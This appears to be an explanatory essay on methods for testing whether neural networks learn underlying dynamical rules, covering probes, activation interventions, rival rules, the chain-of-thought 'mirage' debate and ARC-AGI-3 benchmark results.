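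*x*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *b*·*x*(*t*−1) + *u*(*t*)

Doubling a push must exactly double its effect on every later value, whatever *a* and *b* are. A model trained on such sequences should pass this test with pushes that were not in its training data, even if its estimates of *a* and *b* are slightly wrong.

### Internal probes

Tests of output can't show how a network arrives at its answers. Linear probes can at least show which quantities a network's activations contain. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the quantity, that later layers may never use the information, and that a flexible enough probe may score well even when the information isn't there.

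The last problem is especially relevant to dynamics, because a powerful enough probe can calculate any quantity that follows from the inputs, such as a force. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore favours restricting probes to simple functions, and treats interventions as an important check on whether the network uses what the probe finds.

The parts of a network where a probe works best are often not the parts that most affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the parts that represent the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the same parts, but changing them had no effect on the answer. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports a similar mismatch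 in video models, where the layers from which probes best read physical information were not the ones that most affected the generated motion.

### Interventions

An intervention changes a network's activations and measures the effect on its output. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) used a probe to find the activation direction associated with rightward motion in several video models. In videos where an object would otherwise have rolled left, shifting the activations in that direction reversed the motion much more often than a control shift in the leftward direction. A random shift of the same size would be a useful further control, because the leftward shift only reinforces the existing motion.

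For a known rule, the designer can predict how large the effect should be. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, the researchers ran their logistic-map transformer twice on the same earlier values with different values of the parameter *c*, then copied the output of one attention layer from the second run (the donor) into the first. They scored the share of the effect that this transferred:

share = 1 − (patched − donor)² / (original − donor)²

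with both squared differences averaged over many cases. For example, if the current value is 0.5, the next is 0.6 when *c* = 2.4 and 0.7 when *c* = 2.8. If copying the layer changes the prediction from 0.6 to 0.68, the share is 1 − 0.02²/0.1² = 0.96. Because the differences are squared, a prediction that moves only halfway, to 0.65, already scores 0.75.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, favour directions that fail when researchers intervene on them. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026), a study of forecasting models, points out that even when intervening on a direction changes the output, this does not establish that the model normally uses that direction. Gray's experiments with disabled layers avoid this second problem because they remove part of the normal computation instead of adding to it.

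For sequence models, the effect of an internal change should also last beyond the next prediction. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires a single change to start the intended rollout. That rollout must also differ from those produced by no change, a random change or a change aimed at a different outcome.

Liu and colleagues' force probe would suit such a test. In the circular-orbit example, doubling the internal force should move the predicted horizontal position from 0.980 to about 0.940. Near the output, however, increasing the force may be the same change as shifting the predicted position, so the test could succeed even if the network never used the force. The designer should therefore intervene in an earlier layer, before a probe can read the next position. If the network uses the force, doubling it at every step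 should make the planet move as if its star were twice as heavy, and the generator can supply the correct path for comparison.

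## What a pass or a failure allows one to conclude

A pass shows that a model's answers agree with the rule on the tested cases. It is evidence against any other rule that would have given clearly different answers on those cases, but there are always other rules it doesn't exclude.

Suppose the true rule is *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − 0.5·*x*(*t*−1), and the designer tests a model on starting values between −6 and 6. A second rule does the same calculation but replaces any result above 10 with 10 and any result below −10 with −10.

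| Latest two values | True rule | Rule with limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −6, 6 | 9 | 9 |
| −8, 8 | 12 | 10 |
| −20, 20 | 30 | 10 |

From any start between −6 and 6, the sequence stays between −9 and 9. The two rules therefore agree at every step of every rollout, and no number of test sequences from these starts could distinguish them. The second rule is plausible because a model that chooses each value from a fixed list of tokens can't predict anything larger than the largest value on the list.

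### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how general this problem is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, he coined "grue" for anything that is either examined before some future time *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue. Until *t*, every green emerald examined is also grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the first predicts that the next emerald examined after *t* will be green and the second that it will be blue.

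Goodman argued that "grue" is no more artificial than "green", even though its definition mentions a time. He defined a second word, "bleen", as blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen". He concluded that people prefer "green" because they have used it in far more predictions, which he called entrenchment.

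A sequence model has no prior experience with words, but its encoding and design make some rules easier to learn than others. Data can determine the right answer only within a family of rules the designer has in mind. Arjovsky (2019) argues more generally in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that generalising beyond the training distribution is impossible without assumptions about the task, and that no method does it for every task.

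The simpler rule isn't always the right one. If a passenger walks at speed *u* along a train moving at speed *v*, Newton's mechanics gives a total speed of *u* + *v*, while Einstein's gives

(*u* + *v*) / (1 + *u*·*v*/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. For two speeds of 30 metres per second, the results differ by less than a trillionth of a metre per second. For two speeds of half the speed of light, Newton's formula gives *c* and Einstein's gives 0.8*c*. A model that passes every test at everyday speeds could have learned either.

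The designer should therefore list the plausible rivals before the test, such as copying the nearest training case or limiting large values, and calculate what each would predict. A pass is evidence against a rival only if the rival's predictions differ from the correct ones by clearly more than the model's error. Testing more cases of the same kind only makes the estimate of the error rate more precise. A model that makes no mistakes in 1,000 random cases probably has an error rate below 0.3 per cent on cases of that kind, but this result doesn't show how it would perform with starting values of −20 and 20.

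### Finding the cause of a failure

A failure has at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different follow-up experiment.

| Possible explanation | Follow-up experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The data don't determine the answer | Give the same data to a solver that knows the general form of the rule | The solver finds several answers that fit |
| The seed was unlucky | Train at least ten more runs, changing only the seed | Some of the runs pass |
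| The encoding hides the rule | Encode the same sequences differently | Most runs now pass |
| The training signal is too weak | Keep the sequences but change what the model must predict, for instance several steps in a row | Most runs now pass |
| The model learned a different rule | Compare its errors with the predictions of the listed rivals | The errors match one rival in most runs |

The solver should come first, because it needs no training and can make the other experiments unnecessary. Extra seeds should come next, because with only one run per encoding, we cannot tell whether a better result comes from the encoding or the seed.

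Several disputes in this field are about which row applies. The first row may apply to Kang and colleagues' fast balls, since other laws also fit the training videos. Vafa and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues partly about whether the third row applies. Gray's models recovered the hidden entries of Rule D only with the right training signal.

A change that turns a failure into a pass was sufficient, but it may not have been necessary. Suppose a model passes with a new encoding, but would also have passed with the old one if it had been trained to predict several steps in a row. Calling the encoding "the cause" would then be misleading. To check for this, the designer can test both encodings with and without multi-step training, using ten seeds for each of the four combinations.

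The designer should also rerun the similarity baselines on the new encoding, because a nearest-neighbour predictor may now pass as well.

If none of the first four explanations holds up and the errors match no rival rule, we can conclude only that this kind of network, with this training, did not learn the rule from these data.

### Can, usually does, and did

Researchers draw conclusions of three different strengths from such tests, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

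One successful run is enough to show that an architecture can learn a rule, provided that the success isn't due to a leak or a shortcut. A network with weights set by hand, like Guo and Liu's, supports only the weaker claim that the architecture can represent the rule. Showing that an architecture can't learn a rule requires a proof or a very large number of failures.

Training runs with many random seeds are needed to show that a training setup usually produces a model that follows the rule, because this is a claim about a success rate. The claim applies only to the data, encoding and training length used in those runs.

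The claim "this model generalised" is about one set of weights. Supporting it requires thorough tests of that model but no training runs with other seeds, and it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone trained the model again.

MAC's 3 successes in 15 runs at *k* = 1 show that it can learn to handle the new pairs. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 4 to 48 per cent, so training probably fails more often than it succeeds. Someone with one of the three successful networks could still rely on it for such questions.

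Outsiders can normally test only one trained version of a large commercial model. They can establish what that version did, but not how often the same training would produce the same behaviour.

### When the designer does not control the training data

Large pretrained models are trained on much of the internet, and developers rarely publish a full list of the training data, so outside researchers cannot deliberately divide the cases into training and test sets.

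Drawing test rules at random from a large family makes it very likely that the exact rule is new to the model. Even if a model had trained on a million of the 4.3 billion automata in Burtsev's family, a randomly drawn rule would have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of being among them. However, the model may still have trained on similar rules or on computer programs that simulate automata.

The experimenter can generate all of a small model's training data, and so can know which dynamics the model has not seen, but the results are hard to apply to large models. If a small model passes, that is good evidence that a larger network of the same design could learn the rule, but not that its usual training would teach it. A failure is weaker evidence about a larger model, which may have more capacity and far more varied training data.

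### The chain-of-thought study

In their influential paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. They trained small models from scratch on strings of four letters, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. The models learned to apply two transformations in sequence and to write out the string after each one. One transformation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the last letter to the front, so ABCD becomes DABC.

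The models got every answer right on combinations of transformations they had seen in training, but 0.01 per cent right on new combinations of the same transformations. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to make the length four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage that vanishes when it is pushed beyond training distributions".

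The failure is clear, but the training was extremely narrow. Two transformations form only four ordered pairs, so a model tested on a new pair can have trained on three at most. Two of the four pairs have the same effect, because moving the letters along the alphabet and then rotating the string gives the same result as rotating first. Another pair, moving the letters 13 places twice, restores the original string. Other experiments have found that success on new combinations depends heavily on how many combinations occur in training, so a failure on so few pairs is weak evidence about a model trained on thousands of tasks.

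Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound:

test error ≤ training error + Λ × distance + sampling error

where the distance is between the training and test distributions and Λ is a constant. This limits how large the error can be, but it doesn't show that the error must grow with distance. If the distance is the KL divergence, one of the measures they suggest, it is infinite when training and test have no cases in common. The bound then allows any error at all, including none.

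Fine-tuning on a few in every ten thousand of the new cases quickly fixed the failures. The study interprets this as the model's training distribution growing to include the new cases. Another explanation is that the model already had the parts and needed only a few examples to learn how to combine them. Training a fresh network on the same examples would help decide between these explanations. If the fresh network learned nothing useful, the first must have been reusing something it already had.

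### Replies to the study

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, makes three objections. The first is that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason. This is only a partial answer, because Zhao and colleagues report similar results for models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and for two pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

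Goedecke also argues that applying fixed transformations is computation rather than reasoning, because it never requires a model to notice a mistake and try another approach. This is a good reason not to extend the conclusion to all reasoning. The argument matters less for tests on dynamics, which are designed to measure whether a model applies a known rule correctly.

The third objection is that people also reason badly outside their own fields, and the study doesn't compare the models with people. A comparison would help show how hard the task is. But if people failed the test too, that wouldn't make it more likely that the model had learned the rule.

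A later experiment gives stronger evidence against the study's general conclusion. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on five operations such as reversing or rotating a sequence of symbols. In their written steps, the models recorded the current sequence and the remaining operations. The table shows accuracy on longer series of operations, averaged over three seeds.

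| Training examples | Writes out steps? | 3 operations | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Single operations | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Series of three | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Series of three | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The model in the first row completed most series of three, although it had never been fine-tuned on any series. In another test, one operation occurred in training only by itself, while the others also occurred in series. Accuracy on series of nine was between 67 and 87 per cent, depending on which operation was trained only by itself. The scores on series of three were higher, but they are weaker evidence of generalisation, because about half of those series wouldn't contain that operation if the researchers drew the operations at random.

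Liang and colleagues attribute the success to the reuse of a single step. They prove that the error on a whole series is at most the sum of the errors on its steps times a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps. In a simple version of the argument, if each of nine steps has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is at most 9 per cent.

But reuse doesn't explain all the results. The model in the first row was 91.8 per cent accurate on three operations. If it made independent errors at a constant rate, it would be about 77 per cent accurate on nine, but its accuracy was only 22.3 per cent. Steps near the start of a long series probably look unfamiliar, because the list of remaining operations is longer than any in training. The proof allows for this with a term for the difference between training and test steps.

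The written record also has to contain the full state. Removing the current input and the remaining operations from each step lowered average accuracy on series of seven from 85.4 to 67.6 per cent. For one withheld operation, the standard deviation between seeds was 20 points, so three seeds are too few to establish the usual result of this training.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Liang and colleagues also found that the individual steps must be familiar, but showed that a model can then combine them in unfamiliar ways. Pretraining alone probably doesn't explain their better results, since the 14-billion-parameter model in the earlier study was also pretrained. The larger number of operations and the full record of the state are more likely reasons. Training a small model from scratch with both would test this. It would also avoid a weakness of the later study,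 since Qwen3-4B may well have seen series of such operations before fine-tuning.

A model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on correct records of reasoning but sometimes produced invalid ones, even when its final answer was right. With synthetic tasks, a designer can easily score every step as well as the answer.

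### ARC-AGI-3

Large models have also been tested on tasks whose rules the models' developers did not choose. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then carry out a plan. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, scores each level by how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a model that finds the solution by chance after thousands of attempts gets a low score.

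The games resemble the tests in which a model must infer a new rule from context, except that a player can choose an action that distinguishes between two possible rules, while a sequence model receives whatever data the generator provides.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* gives that model's best score as 100 per cent.

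In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. At the low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent in the standard setup and 98.0 per cent in the adapted one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

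The test setup is therefore a sixth possible explanation for a failure. As in the experiment with incomplete written steps, a model that loses part of its working state may fail even though it can infer the rule. The standard score is still useful, because deciding what to write down is also a skill. But on its own, a score of 17.5 per cent on that setup would have been poor evidence that the model couldn't work out unfamiliar rules.

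These results also show that it is risky to judge large models by small ones. In the same table, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 per cent on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while the larger Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra's pass is strong evidence that the model inferred the rules of these games. At its highest reasoning setting, on the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels, so blind trial and error is an unlikely explanation. ARC Prize also found that the model's notes recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact symbolic form. An experimenter could test whether the model relies on these notes by changing one rule in them and checking whether its next moves follow the changed rule.

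The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that chain of thought always fails beyond the training distribution. The games may have been within that distribution, since the models' training data may have included many similar ones. But if every success counts as proof that a case was familiar, no result could contradict the claim. A fair test has to measure how far a game is from the training data independently of whether the model succeeds, and nobody can do that for these games without knowing the training data.

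ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed, deterministic rules and definite goals. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about such models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model builds symbolic models of the games, but says the key question is how robust this ability is. A designer could begin to answer it with a generator that changes the rules of a game one at a time. Plotting the score against the number of changed rules would show whether the model still plays well as the game becomes less like the original.
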